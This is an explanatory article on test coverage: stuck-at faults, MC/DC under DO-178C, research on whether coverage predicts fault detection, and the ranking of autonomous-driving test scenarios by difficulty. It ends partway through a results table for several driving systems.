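A chip whose design meets every timing limit can still leave the factory with a broken or short-circuited wire. Trying all inputs to find such defects would take too long, since a circuit with 64 inputs and no memory has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, about 18 billion billion. Test engineers instead list possible faults. In the stuck-at model, a faulty wire always carries 0 or always carries 1. A circuit with a million wires has two million such faults, assuming that only one occurs at a time. Stuck-at coverage is the percentage of these faults that make the chip give a wrong output in at least one test.

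Consider a circuit that computes (A and B) or C. One gate combines A and B into an intermediate signal D, and another combines D with C into the output Z. The five wires have ten possible stuck-at faults, and four tests detect them all. T (true) stands for 1 and F (false) for 0:

| Values of A, B, C | Correct output | Wires whose stuck-at-0 fault the test detects | Wires whose stuck-at-1 fault the test detects |
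|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | T | A, B, D, Z | none |
| FTF | F | none | A, C, D, Z |
| TFF | F | none | B, C, D, Z |
| TFT | T | C, Z | none |

If wire A is stuck at 0, for example, the test TTF gives F instead of T.

A chip that passes a set of tests with complete stuck-at coverage has none of the listed faults. Passing gives no evidence that the design is right, because test engineers take the expected outputs from the design itself. The tests can also miss defects that don't behave like stuck-at faults. For example, a weak transistor may produce the right value too late, which a test with a slow clock will miss, so chip makers also test for late signals at full speed.

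Functional coverage helps engineers find design errors before the chip is made. They list situations from the specification and record which ones occur in simulations, often with random inputs. For a queue that holds data waiting for transmission, they might combine three levels (empty, partly full and full) with four operations (read, write, both and neither), giving 12 combinations. If no simulation includes a write to a full queue, engineers can see that this combination is missing. If the queue fails only when it is reset during a write, coverage can reach 100% without including the failure, because resets were not on the list. A separate checking program must compare the simulated outputs with the correct ones, since reaching a situation does not show that the queue handled it properly.

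### From statements to conditions

In software, branch coverage, also called decision coverage, goes further than statement coverage by requiring every decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Suppose a car should brake if its radar reports an obstacle (A) and its camera confirms it (B), or if the driver presses the pedal (C). The decision is (A and B) or C, as in the circuit. The tests TTF and FTF achieve full branch coverage, because the car brakes in the first and not in the second. A faulty program that ignores the camera and the pedal and brakes whenever A is true would pass both.

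Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would reveal this fault. A condition is a true-or-false expression that contains no "and" or "or", such as "the camera confirms the obstacle". *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) defines MC/DC as requiring tests to use every entry and exit of the program, make every condition both true and false, and show that each condition independently affects the decision. To show independence, a tester changes one condition, keeps the others fixed and checks that the decision changes.

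Four of the eight possible tests are enough for (A and B) or C:

| Condition | Pair of tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | TTF and FTF | changes from T to F |
| B | TTF and TFF | changes from T to F |
| C | TFT and TFF | changes from T to F |

The faulty program that brakes whenever A is true fails the TFF test, because it brakes when the camera has not confirmed the obstacle. These four tests also found every stuck-at fault in the circuit. To show that a condition matters on its own, the tester must set the other conditions so that changing this one changes the output. With those settings, a stuck wire also changes the output.

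MC/DC saves more tests as the number of conditions in a decision grows. *Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) notes that the number of combinations of n conditions grows as 2ⁿ. According to Dupuy and Leveson, the number of tests for MC/DC grows only in proportion to n and can be as low as n + 1. A decision with ten conditions can therefore need as few as 11 tests instead of 1,024.

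The four tests leave other faults undetected. Suppose the programmer writes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one side is true, where the specification has "or". The program still passes all four tests. In the untested case TTT, the radar and camera both detect an obstacle and the driver presses the pedal, but the car does not brake.

Some decisions do not allow the required pairs. In "speed > 10 or speed > 20", no speed makes the second condition true and the first false, so a tester can't show that the second matters on its own. *EQ-Robin* (2025), which presents a method for generating test sets, uses the strict form of MC/DC, in which a condition without such a pair counts as uncovered. It also mentions difficulties caused by programming languages that skip unneeded conditions. In "A and B", for instance, many languages do not evaluate B if A is false. A condition may also change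 the decision without affecting anything the tester can observe, and researchers have proposed a stricter criterion, Observable MC/DC, for this case.

### What the avionics standard requires

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, grades programs from level A to level E by the consequences of a failure. Dupuy and Leveson describe level A, under the earlier DO-178B, as software that could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain that DO-178B requires MC/DC only at level A, and DO-178C keeps this rule. Level B requires decision coverage, level C requires statement coverage, and levels D and E require no structural coverage. According to *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024), the automotive standard ISO 26262 also uses MC/DC.

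Under the standard, engineers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure which code those tests exercised. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) attributes a gap in coverage to a missing requirement or to program behavior that nobody specified. A gap can also come from a missing test or from code that can never run. An engineer who writes a test just to execute the missed code raises the coverage percentage without finding out why that code is there.

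The definition of a decision affects how much testing DO-178C requires. If only branch points counted as decisions, a programmer could store the result of a long expression in a variable, branch on that variable alone, and need no MC/DC tests for the expression. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) cites CAST-10, a paper from the certification authorities, which points out that this reading makes MC/DC less thorough. The literal definition in DO-178C includes such expressions wherever they occur.

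Hayhurst and colleagues also explain why regulators use structural coverage to judge whether testing is complete. They argue that statistical quality control works well for physical devices but not for software, and that nobody has been able to define an objective measure of software quality. One reason for relying on structural coverage, in their view, is that it is dangerous to draw conclusions from anything short of testing every input.

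### What coverage presupposes

To measure coverage, engineers need a list of items to cover, such as the wires in a circuit diagram or the statements and decisions in source code. The list must also correspond to where faults can occur. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on its numerical weights rather than on written decisions, so researchers have proposed separate coverage measures for networks.

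Coverage also presupposes that results are repeatable. If the same input can produce different outputs, one pass does not show that the controller will handle even that input correctly next time. *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (Peleska, 2013) describes tests generated from a model of the required behaviour, in which each observed input, output and time must match the model exactly. Peleska considers this strict comparison suitable for many safety-critical controllers, because the control decisions of each sequential component must be deterministic. When several components run at once, the order of their outputs can vary, so his testing tool allows a set deviation in value and a set delay for each output. To repeat a test of a controller with memory, the tester must also restore what it has stored from earlier inputs.

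Coverage criteria also rely on the homogeneity assumption from partition testing, since one test represents all the inputs that exercise the same statement or decision. A fault in a satellite's control software violated this assumption. A threshold that should have been 0.0017453 radians per second was 1.7453, a thousand times too high. Any test that reaches the comparison covers it, but only rotation speeds between the two values give a wrong result. Dupuy and Leveson found the error by testing the required functions.

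### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known evidence against coverage as a measure of test quality. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five open-source Java systems with between about 80,000 and 724,000 lines of code. From each system's existing tests, they drew 1,000 random sets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the system had enough), for a total of 31,000 sets.

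Inozemtseva and Holmes measured how well each set found faults by using mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as a reversed condition or a missing call. They recorded the share of mutants that each set detected, along with its statement coverage, decision coverage and modified condition coverage, which is closely related to MC/DC. They then compared the sets' ranking by coverage with their ranking by detection, using a coefficient that is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

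When test sets of all sizes were pooled, coverage and mutant detection were highly correlated, with coefficients between 0.79 and 0.95. Because larger sets cover more code and detect more mutants, Inozemtseva and Holmes repeated the comparison among sets of equal size. The correlation fell in every system, from at least 0.80 to almost zero in the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 in Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. Stricter forms of coverage predicted detection no better than statement coverage.

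Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested code but should not be a quality target, and that the MC/DC requirement in DO-178B may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data only weakly support the point about aviation, because even the complete test sets of the five systems reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, whereas aviation requires full coverage at level A. They acknowledge that their test sets rarely reached very high coverage and that some earlier studies found a benefit only at such levels. They also discarded up to 35% of a system's mutants because no existing test detected these mutants, which they assumed behaved like the original program.

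Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this kind of experiment. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that developers write tests for a feature, a known bug or uncovered code, rather than aiming for a fixed number of tests. Coverage and the number of tests therefore rise together. Holding one fixed necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, so the weaker correlation does not show that the number of tests was the real cause.

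Chen and colleagues also found a statistical problem in later studies that recorded only whether a test set detected one particular fault. If a proportion p of the sets detects it, and the other variable follows a normal distribution, the correlation can't exceed

r = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is 0.80 for p = 0.5 and only 0.58 for p = 0.9. One fault in their data had 6,068 tests, of which 23 detected it. A random tenth of the tests includes at least one of the 23 with a probability of 0.91, so a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only 0.56. This limit does not apply directly to the 2014 figures, which measured the share of many mutants, but the objection to fixing the size does.

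In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in Java programs. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order, keeping only those that covered new code, until they had matched the coverage of the full set. They repeated this 100 times and compared the results with random selections of the same size. On average, the tests chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. Selecting tests by the mutants they detected was no better than selecting by coverage at the same size, although additional tests could still detect new mutants when there was no new code left to cover.

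These results support using coverage to choose tests, but not treating two test sets with equal coverage as equally good. When Chen and colleagues reduced test sets that detected a fault to smaller ones with the same coverage, many of the smaller sets missed the fault.

### Untested code and correct code

Engineers who call coverage useful may mean that it exposes untested parts of a program, or that full coverage shows that the program is correct. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

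Dupuy and Leveson tested the attitude control software of the HETE-2 research satellite, about 6,000 lines of C. They first tested its required functions, then measured MC/DC and wrote more tests to cover the gaps. Most of the gaps were in error-handling code. For example, the satellite had two magnetometers, but neither had ever failed in the simulations, so no test had made the software switch between them. The additional tests took about 40% of the total testing time and found important errors that functional testing had missed, including some that weaker coverage criteria could not have revealed. Dupuy and Leveson stress that a single program cannot settle the question.

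Ordinary software has similar gaps. *Testability First!* (2019) cites a study by Petric and colleagues of seven open-source Java projects whose tests reached only about 30% of the defective methods. Google developers now use a method that flags uncovered code if it runs often in service or resembles well-tested code. According to *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), an evaluation in four programming languages found measurable improvements in test quality.

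Even complete coverage does not show that code is correct. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) compares the coverage of source files with the defects found in them, and reports multiple defects in several files with 100% coverage. Differences in branch coverage accounted for only 3.6% of the variation in defects. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* cites Kochhar and colleagues, who found no significant relationship between a project's coverage and its number of bugs after release. Developers may write more tests for difficult code, which would make these comparisons understate the benefit of testing.

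To find a fault, a test must also check whether the result is correct. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between a test set's ability to find faults and its number of assertions, the statements that compare actual results with expected ones. A test without assertions can cover a whole program and detect only crashes.

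Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, had 11 large language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. To examine the source of the tests' expected results, they gave the models either the corrected code or the faulty code. With the corrected code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also found more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation was weak among test sets from the same model. With the faulty code, coverage did not predict bug detection in any comparison.

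One of the faulty methods compares two pieces of text and wrongly reports a difference when Java stores them as different types of object. Given this code, a model generated a test that expects the wrong answer, so the faulty method passes and the correct version would fail.

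## Ordering driving scenarios from easy to hard

Worst-case testing of driving systems depends on how testers define "harder". Chip designers have to know whether heat or cold makes a circuit slower before they can choose a worst case. In traffic, it is often less obvious which change makes a scenario harder. A faster ego vehicle, for example, gets through a junction sooner but needs more room to stop on the other side.

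Some researchers rank the starting positions and speeds of the vehicles by difficulty. Others rank complete test cases, including everything the other vehicles will do. Still others rank finished runs by how close the ego vehicle came to a crash.

### Traffic density and time to collision

The simplest way to order scenarios is by traffic density, which testers measure as the average distance between the ego vehicle and the vehicles around it, or between successive vehicles in a lane. This order misranks slow traffic. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s². In a jam, at 5 m/s and 10 m behind another car, it needs only 2.5 m to stop if the car ahead stops suddenly. On a motorway, at 30 m/s with a gap of 40 m, it needs 90 m, yet the jam ranks as harder because its gaps are shorter.

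Time to collision takes speed into account. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, define it for two vehicles in a lane as the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. They also give a formula for the deceleration the following vehicle needs to avoid a crash, which is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. The two measures can rank the same situations differently:

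| Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m/s | 2 s | 1.25 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 2 s | 5 m/s² |
| 75 m | 30 m/s | 2.5 s | 6 m/s² |

A car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² cannot avoid the crash in the last row by braking, even though that row is the easiest by time to collision. In the first row, gentle braking is enough. Time to collision also gives no warning when two cars travel at the same speed. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, 5 m apart, the time to collision is infinite, but the rear car will crash if the car ahead brakes hard.

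The lowest time to collision in a run also depends on how the ego vehicle drives. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran three driving programs in simulations that started from recorded traffic scenes. In one comparison, where the same rule-based program controlled the other vehicles, time to collision fell below three seconds in 3.3% of runs for a program that had learned by trial and error, and in 1.0% and 0.8% of runs for two rule-based programs. The learned program was at fault in no collisions, while the rule-based ones were at fault in 0.1% and 0.3% of runs. These collisions are too few to show which program is safer. The difference in near misses is clearer, but it comes from the programs' driving styles, so such a measure cannot rank the tests independently of the program being tested.

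### Safe outcomes and drivable area

Testers can also rate how hard a starting state is by calculating the share of possible movements of all the vehicles that end safely. A lower share means a harder case. There are too many possibilities to list, so testers usually estimate the share by choosing actions at random at each time step. Li and colleagues warn that this random sampling becomes inefficient over long sequences.

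Drivable area, a related measure, is the area of road that the ego vehicle could reach without a collision, added up over time. Li and colleagues describe a method by Althoff and Lutz that keeps the other vehicles at constant speed and adjusts their starting positions to minimize this area.

Both measures reflect how much freedom the ego vehicle has, but not which actions are available to it. Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane 20 m ahead. In one scenario, a lorry is following too closely for the ego vehicle to brake safely, but there are many safe paths across a wide, empty hard shoulder. In the other, nothing is behind, but barriers line both sides of the lane, so the only safe action is to brake. Both measures rank the scenario with the barriers as harder because it has fewer safe options, but a controller that always brakes in its lane passes that test and fails the one with the lorry.

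Random sampling also exaggerates the difficulty of the case with the barriers. Few random combinations of steering and pedal commands bring a car to a controlled stop, but almost any driving system has an emergency brake function that does.

### Comparing the safe courses themselves

Li and colleagues compare the safe courses of action themselves. A course of action is the complete sequence of the ego vehicle's positions and speeds. If test cases A and B have the same road layout and the same initial state of the ego vehicle, A is at least as hard as B when every safe course in A is also safe in B. In symbols, this is S(A) ⊆ S(B), where S(A) and S(B) are the sets of safe courses in the two cases.

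This definition gives testers a reason to extend a result from a case A to an easier case B. If the ego vehicle passes A by taking a certain course, that course is also safe in B, so the vehicle could pass B by taking it too. As in the braking example, this doesn't show that the vehicle's controller would pass B.

The order is partial. The lorry and the barriers leave different courses open, so neither case is harder than the other. Two cases can also be equally hard, if the same courses are safe in both. This matters when testers count failures. Li and colleagues report that the test generator DoppelTest produced 330 scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of those 52 were distinct. The other 48 differed from these four only in objects that should not have affected the ego vehicle's driving.

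As a tester makes a case harder, such as by moving other vehicles closer, the set of safe courses shrinks until none is left. The hardest fair test is the last one before that point. It is difficult to find in ordinary traffic because determining whether any safe course exists can be as complex as designing a driving system. Some testers search for a safe course with a reference controller or a mathematical solver. If the search fails, they may discard a test that a better controller could have passed.

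### The hardest feasible test at a junction

Li and colleagues avoid this search by analysing short situations with a single conflict, in which the ego vehicle must give way. Because the other vehicles have priority, they don't need to react to the ego vehicle, and the tester can fix their movements in advance.

In their merge scenario, the ego vehicle approaches a main road at speed v_e. It is x_e from the conflict point, where its route meets that of an arriving vehicle, which is x_a from the same point. A front vehicle is x_f beyond the conflict point on the ego vehicle's route. They make the test as hard as possible by having the arriving vehicle travel at the speed limit vl and the front vehicle stand still.

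The ego vehicle has two choices. It can be cautious and stop before the conflict point, or it can make progress by accelerating and going first. Whether either is possible depends on three functions that describe its brakes and engine:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
- TA(x, v) is the time it takes to cover a distance x when it accelerates from speed v.
- VA(x, v) is the speed it reaches over that distance.

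Stopping is possible if B(v_e) ≤ x_e. (Li and colleagues once print this inequality the wrong way round.) Going first requires the ego vehicle to reach the conflict point before the arriving vehicle, which gets there after x_a/vl seconds, so TA(x_e, v_e) ≤ x_a/vl. The ego vehicle must then be able to stop behind the front vehicle, so B(VA(x_e, v_e)) ≤ x_f. The smallest distances that meet these conditions are

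x̂_a = TA(x_e, v_e) · vl and x̂_f = B(VA(x_e, v_e)).

If acceleration a and braking deceleration b are constant, B(v) is v²/(2b), as in the earlier braking example, and the other two functions are

VA(x, v) = √(v² + 2ax) and TA(x, v) = (VA(x, v) − v)/a.

In one example, an ego vehicle is 12 m from the conflict point and travelling at 5 m/s. It can accelerate at a = 2 m/s² and brake at b = 5 m/s², and the speed limit on the main road is 15 m/s. The ego vehicle can stop in 2.5 m, so it is able to wait before the conflict point. If it accelerates instead, it reaches the conflict point after 1.77 seconds at 8.5 m/s and then needs 7.3 m to stop. An arriving vehicle at the speed limit covers 26.6 m in those 1.77 seconds. The hardest feasible test for going first therefore has x̂_a ≈ 26.6 m and x̂_f = 7.3 m.

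Useful starting distances also have an upper limit. At a constant 5 m/s, the ego vehicle reaches the conflict point in 2.4 seconds, while the arriving vehicle covers 36 m. If the arriving vehicle starts farther away, the ego vehicle can go first without changing its speed, so passing the test is little evidence that it noticed the other vehicle. Between 26.6 and 36 m, the ego vehicle has to accelerate to go first. The arriving vehicle covers this range in about 0.6 seconds, so a test generator that picks distances at random will rarely choose one within it.

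Each combination of x_e and v_e needs its own calculation. If the ego vehicle starts at 8 m/s instead of 5 m/s, x̂_a falls from 26.6 to 19.4 m because the vehicle arrives sooner, but x̂_f rises from 7.3 to 11.2 m because it arrives faster. Neither starting speed is harder in every respect, so passing at one doesn't show that the controller would pass at the other.

### More than one hardest case

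Li and colleagues treat the pair (x̂_a, x̂_f) as a corner. In their analysis, the ego vehicle cannot go first if the arriving vehicle is closer than x̂_a or the front vehicle is closer than x̂_f. The first limit holds because the ego vehicle cannot reach the conflict point any sooner, but if the front vehicle is closer than x̂_f, the ego vehicle may still be able to go first by accelerating less hard.

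Suppose the arriving vehicle starts 30 m away and needs 2 seconds to reach the conflict point. The ego vehicle can cover its 12 m in exactly 2 seconds by accelerating at only 1 m/s², arriving at 7 m/s. It then needs 4.9 m to stop instead of 7.3 m. A test with x_a = 30 m and x_f = 5 m is therefore feasible, although the corner rule excludes it. Passing the corner test doesn't guarantee passing this one, because the ego vehicle would hit the front vehicle if it accelerated as hard as before. The merge has a series of hardest cases, in which the front vehicle can be closer when the arriving vehicle is farther away. Testers who use only the corner will miss the cases that require moderate acceleration.

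The corner's position also depends on how going first safely is defined. The formula for x̂_a treats the vehicles as points and allows them to reach the conflict point at the same moment. In the earlier merging example, the vehicles must not both be within 5 m of the point at once, so the ego vehicle must travel 17 m to leave that zone before the other vehicle enters.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, set a stricter condition for merging. The ego vehicle may have to stop just beyond the merge point, so they require the arriving vehicle to have room to brake to a halt before that point. This adds its stopping distance, B(vl), which is 22.5 m if it brakes as hard as the ego vehicle. The three conditions give very different limits for the example:

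| Condition for going first | Shortest x_a if the ego vehicle accelerates | Shortest x_a at a constant 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the conflict point no later than the arriving vehicle | 26.6 m | 36 m |
| Leave a zone of 5 m on either side before it enters | 39.8 m | 56 m |
| Leave it room to stop before the merge point | 49.1 m | 58.5 m |

If the arriving vehicle is 35 m away, the ego vehicle's decision to wait looks overcautious under the condition in the first row, but it is the only safe choice under the other two. Testers therefore have to state what they count as safe before they call any test the hardest feasible one. The first condition is too lenient for real vehicles, which are several metres long.

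### Does a more distant vehicle always make a test easier?

Li and colleagues use the subset definition to justify a simpler rule. Under this rule, one test case is less critical than another if at every moment the arriving vehicle is at least as far away and no faster, and the front vehicle is at least as far away and no slower. They reason that any safe course in the harder case is also safe in the easier one. They don't prove this, and a counterexample that is not theirs shows that it is only partly true.

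The claim holds when the ego vehicle goes first. If the ego vehicle clears the conflict point before an arriving vehicle gets there, it also does so when the arriving vehicle is farther away or slower. The claim also holds for the front vehicle, because a course that keeps the ego vehicle behind the front vehicle still does so when the front vehicle is farther ahead.

The claim fails when the ego vehicle crosses behind the arriving vehicle. For example, if the two routes cross and then separate, an arriving vehicle that starts 10 m from the conflict point at 15 m/s passes it after 0.7 seconds. The ego vehicle, 12 m away, can keep to 5 m/s and cross safely after 2.4 seconds. If the arriving vehicle instead starts 36 m away, it also reaches the point after 2.4 seconds, and the two collide. Slowing the arriving vehicle can have the same effect, since at about 4.2 m/s it takes 2.4 seconds to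 cover the original 10 m.

By the subset definition, the case with the more distant vehicle is harder. The ego vehicle needs at least 1.77 seconds to reach the conflict point, even at full acceleration. The vehicle that started 10 m away has gone by then, so it makes none of the ego vehicle's possible courses unsafe, whereas the vehicle at 36 m makes some of them unsafe.

The error comes from comparing fixed courses. A driver who follows the rule "wait until the other vehicle has passed, then cross" is safe in both cases but takes a different course in each. Testers can repair the order by comparing only courses in which the ego vehicle goes first, or by comparing rules that respond to the traffic. With the first repair, passing a test is evidence about more distant vehicles only if the ego vehicle went first, because waiting doesn't show that it can judge a gap.

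### Tests that are too easy

Li and colleagues call a scenario irrelevant if the ego vehicle can pass it without changing its initial speed. False acceptance, or passing by luck, is most likely in these scenarios. In the junction example with a 5 m zone and no front vehicle, a car that holds 5 m/s whatever the traffic does collides only if the arriving vehicle starts between 16 and 56 m away. If testers chose starting distances evenly between 0 and 200 m, this car would pass 80% of the tests.

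A car that refuses to enter the junction would pass all of these tests if the only criterion is avoiding a collision. Li and colleagues therefore want tests to check progress as well as safety. For the same reason, they doubt the value of the accident rates per mile that companies publish. A car can follow another along a motorway for a long time using one simple rule for keeping its distance, so they consider the number of conflicts a car met, and how each ended, more informative than the miles it drove.

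### Crashes that other vehicles cause

Many test generators are prone to the opposite error, false rejection, because they search for crashes without checking whether the ego vehicle could have avoided them safely. *DynNPC* (Lu, Tian et al., 2024) gives three examples from earlier methods. In the first, another vehicle rear-ends the stationary ego vehicle. In the second, a vehicle changes lanes abruptly just in front of the ego vehicle. In the third, a speeding vehicle runs a red light and hits the ego vehicle.

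Several studies have examined how often the other vehicles were to blame. Besides the AV-Fuzzer figures given earlier, Li and colleagues collect counts for another test generator, DriveFuzz, for the Carla Leaderboard, a public benchmark for driving systems, and for an experiment with random starting positions by Huai and colleagues:

| Origin of the crashes | Crashes examined | Not the ego vehicle's fault |
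|---|---|---|
| Random starts, other vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
| Carla Leaderboard | 104 | 25 (24%) |

The experiment with random starts took 240 hours. *DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experiment revealed no faults in the driving system. The other vehicles followed fixed paths at constant speed, so they would drive into anything in their way.

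More recent generators still have this problem. Wu and colleagues compared their own method, AdvScene, with the earlier SceneControl. The ego vehicle was at fault in almost a quarter of the collisions AdvScene generated and about a tenth of those SceneControl generated. SceneControl produced more than twice as many collisions, so a tester who counted only collisions would have rated it higher.

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies judged fault differently. Wu and colleagues blame the ego vehicle if its front edge hits something while it is moving at more than 0.5 m/s. This rule is easy to automate, but they note that a slight change in the initial scene can shift the fault from one vehicle to the other. For *DiaVio*, two of the researchers spent three days judging 211 crashes by hand. A language model judged the same crashes in two hours and agreed with them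 on liability in about 94% of cases. This is better than a crude rule, but by less than the 94% suggests, because always blaming the other vehicle would have been right for 79% of the AV-Fuzzer crashes.

Researchers have also tried to prevent such crashes by restricting how the other vehicles behave. In *DynNPC*, these vehicles choose their manoeuvres during the simulation, in response to the ego vehicle and the traffic lights. For example, a vehicle may slow down in front of the ego vehicle only if it is at least 30 m ahead, and it cannot brake harder than the driving system under test. In experiments with Apollo, the share of violations caused by the ego vehicle was on average 125% higher than with four other generators. Li and colleagues are sceptical of vehicles that react like this, because priority can change during the encounter. They think making such vehicles both challenging and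 fair is as hard as designing a safe driving system.

### Fault and avoidability

A driver can sometimes avoid a collision that is someone else's fault. For example, a driver with a green light is not to blame if someone else runs a red one, but may still have had time to brake. A test is informative if the ego vehicle had a safe course and did not take it, whoever broke the rules. The counts in the table therefore don't show exactly how many of the failures were false rejections.

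The original *AV-Fuzzer* paper (2020) sorts the violations that the generator found in Apollo into five types and traces them to deficiencies in the software. Two of the types resemble real accidents reported to the Californian authorities. A crash can expose a weakness in the driving system even when the other vehicle is at fault, so the later finding on blame does not mean that all 151 crashes are worthless.

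Yang and colleagues calculate a danger distance, within which the ego vehicle can't avoid hitting a slower vehicle ahead even if it brakes fully at once. For constant speeds and braking, their formula simplifies to (v_e − v_n)²/(2b), where v_e is the ego vehicle's speed, v_n is the other vehicle's speed and b is the ego vehicle's braking deceleration. If a car at 10 m/s cuts in front of an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s², the danger distance is 10 m.

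*AuthSim* also calculates a boundary distance that allows for reaction time and pessimistically assumes that the ego vehicle is still accelerating before it reacts. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the distance is about 17 m. If a car cuts in at 8 m, braking alone cannot prevent a crash, whereas at 14 m the result depends on how quickly the ego vehicle responds. *AuthSim* therefore trains the other vehicles to enter the region between the two distances. On average, they cut in at distances 5% longer than with existing methods, a modest gain.

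### The case for unavoidable crashes

Some tests that no driving system could pass are still worth running. Lu and colleagues write in *DynNPC* that a driving system should behave safely and appropriately when others break the rules, but cannot be expected to cope with physically impossible behaviour. However, real drivers do run red lights and cut in too closely, and some of the resulting crashes are unavoidable. Li and colleagues test only situations in which the ego vehicle must give way and the others obey the rules. This makes failures easy to interpret but leaves out every case in which another driver ignores the ego vehicle's right of way.

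In such a case, the controller can still affect how bad the crash is. Suppose the car in the last example cuts in at 6 m, well within the danger distance (these numbers are illustrative, not published results). If the ego vehicle brakes fully at once, it hits the other car at a closing speed of 6.3 m/s. If it brakes half a second later, the closing speed is 9.5 m/s and the impact has more than twice the energy. A test that records only whether there was a collision would give both controllers the same failing result.

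Unavoidable cases also help testers locate the limit. Testers rarely know a vehicle's braking and acceleration exactly, so a calculated value such as x̂_a is only an estimate. Li and colleagues therefore run tests around the calculated corner. Beyond the corner, going first is impossible but waiting is still safe, so tests there also check whether the driving system recognizes a gap that is too short.

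Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on when the test begins. If the simulation starts when the other car cuts in at 6 m, no controller can prevent the collision. If it starts five seconds earlier, a controller might notice the other car drifting towards the lane marking and slow down in time. A tester who discards the crash as unavoidable would then overlook a mistake the controller made before the other car cut in.

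Testers who include unavoidable crashes need to score them separately, for example by impact speed or reaction time. If they count these crashes as ordinary failures, a scenario generator can make any driving system look dangerous by producing more of them.

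## Do driving systems that pass hard tests also pass easier ones?

Engineers who can rank test cases by difficulty can check whether a driving system behaves monotonically. They give it a hard case, make the case easier step by step, and see whether it ever fails after it has passed. By 2025, Li and colleagues had results for eight driving systems, five of which had failed tests that were easier than ones they had passed. Their 2024 study of four modular systems had assumed that any well-designed system must behave monotonically.

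Li and colleagues call monotone behaviour "rationality" because a driving system that gets through a hard case by always picking the best available action should also get through an easier one. Their tests treat a case as easier when the arriving vehicle and the vehicle standing ahead are both at least as far away as in the harder one.

### How the tests worked

The four modular systems are Apollo, Autoware and the driving programs that come with the simulators Carla and LGSVL. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) added four end-to-end systems: InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. MILE's neural network produces acceleration and steering commands directly, while the networks of the other three produce a trajectory that a conventional controller turns into commands. InterFuser also has a separate safety module that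 adjusts the speed to nearby vehicles, and LMDrive's network includes a large language model adapted to camera images and laser scans.

The tests were run in the Carla simulator and covered four situations: merging onto a main road at a yield sign, changing lanes around a parked vehicle, crossing a junction with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. In the first three, the ego vehicle has to give way to an arriving vehicle, and a parked vehicle is farther along its route. The fourth has no arriving vehicle. The light turns yellow as the test begins, and the ego vehicle has three seconds to enter the junction and two more to leave it.

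For each situation and starting speed, the testers used a grid of distances, with the arriving vehicle starting up to 40 m away and the parked vehicle up to 520 m away. If a system waited at every distance up to 40 m, the testers moved the arriving vehicle back as far as 520 m to see whether the system would ever go. The end-to-end systems started from rest or at 4 m/s. In the merges and crossings, they started at their braking distance from the conflict point, the last place from which they could stop in time. At 4 m/s, this distance was 1.9 m for Transfuser.

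Each test of an end-to-end system ran five times, because Carla's simulated camera images vary slightly between runs even when the scene is identical. LMDrive adds more variation by discarding some of its laser data at random. The other three always respond the same way to the same sensor data.

In these tests, a driving system also controlled the arriving vehicle. That vehicle had no fixed path, and it could brake for the ego vehicle or fail to. In LMDrive's tests, the arriving vehicle made the same wrong turns as the ego vehicle, which suggests the same system drove both.

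### What went wrong, and how often

Li and colleagues sort the results into several types of failure:

- A failure at the switch happens where a system changes from waiting to going first. It typically goes when the gap is still too short.
- A failure on an easier case happens away from the switch, after the system has passed a test in which the other vehicles were closer.
- Needless caution means waiting although the gap is long enough to go.
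- An overall failure means that the system fails at every combination of distances from a given starting position and speed, either by never going or by driving unsafely.

The table gives the first two as percentages of the tests in a situation. For failures at the switch, it shows the lowest and highest figures among the situations where they occurred.

| System | Failures at the switch | Failures on easier cases | Other results |
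|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% to 55.4% | 3.9% of lane changes | needless caution in 12.7% of merges |
| Autoware | 16.7% to 61.2% | none | never changes lanes |
| Carla | 9.0% to 47.5% | none | from half its starts, never changes lanes or crosses at lights |
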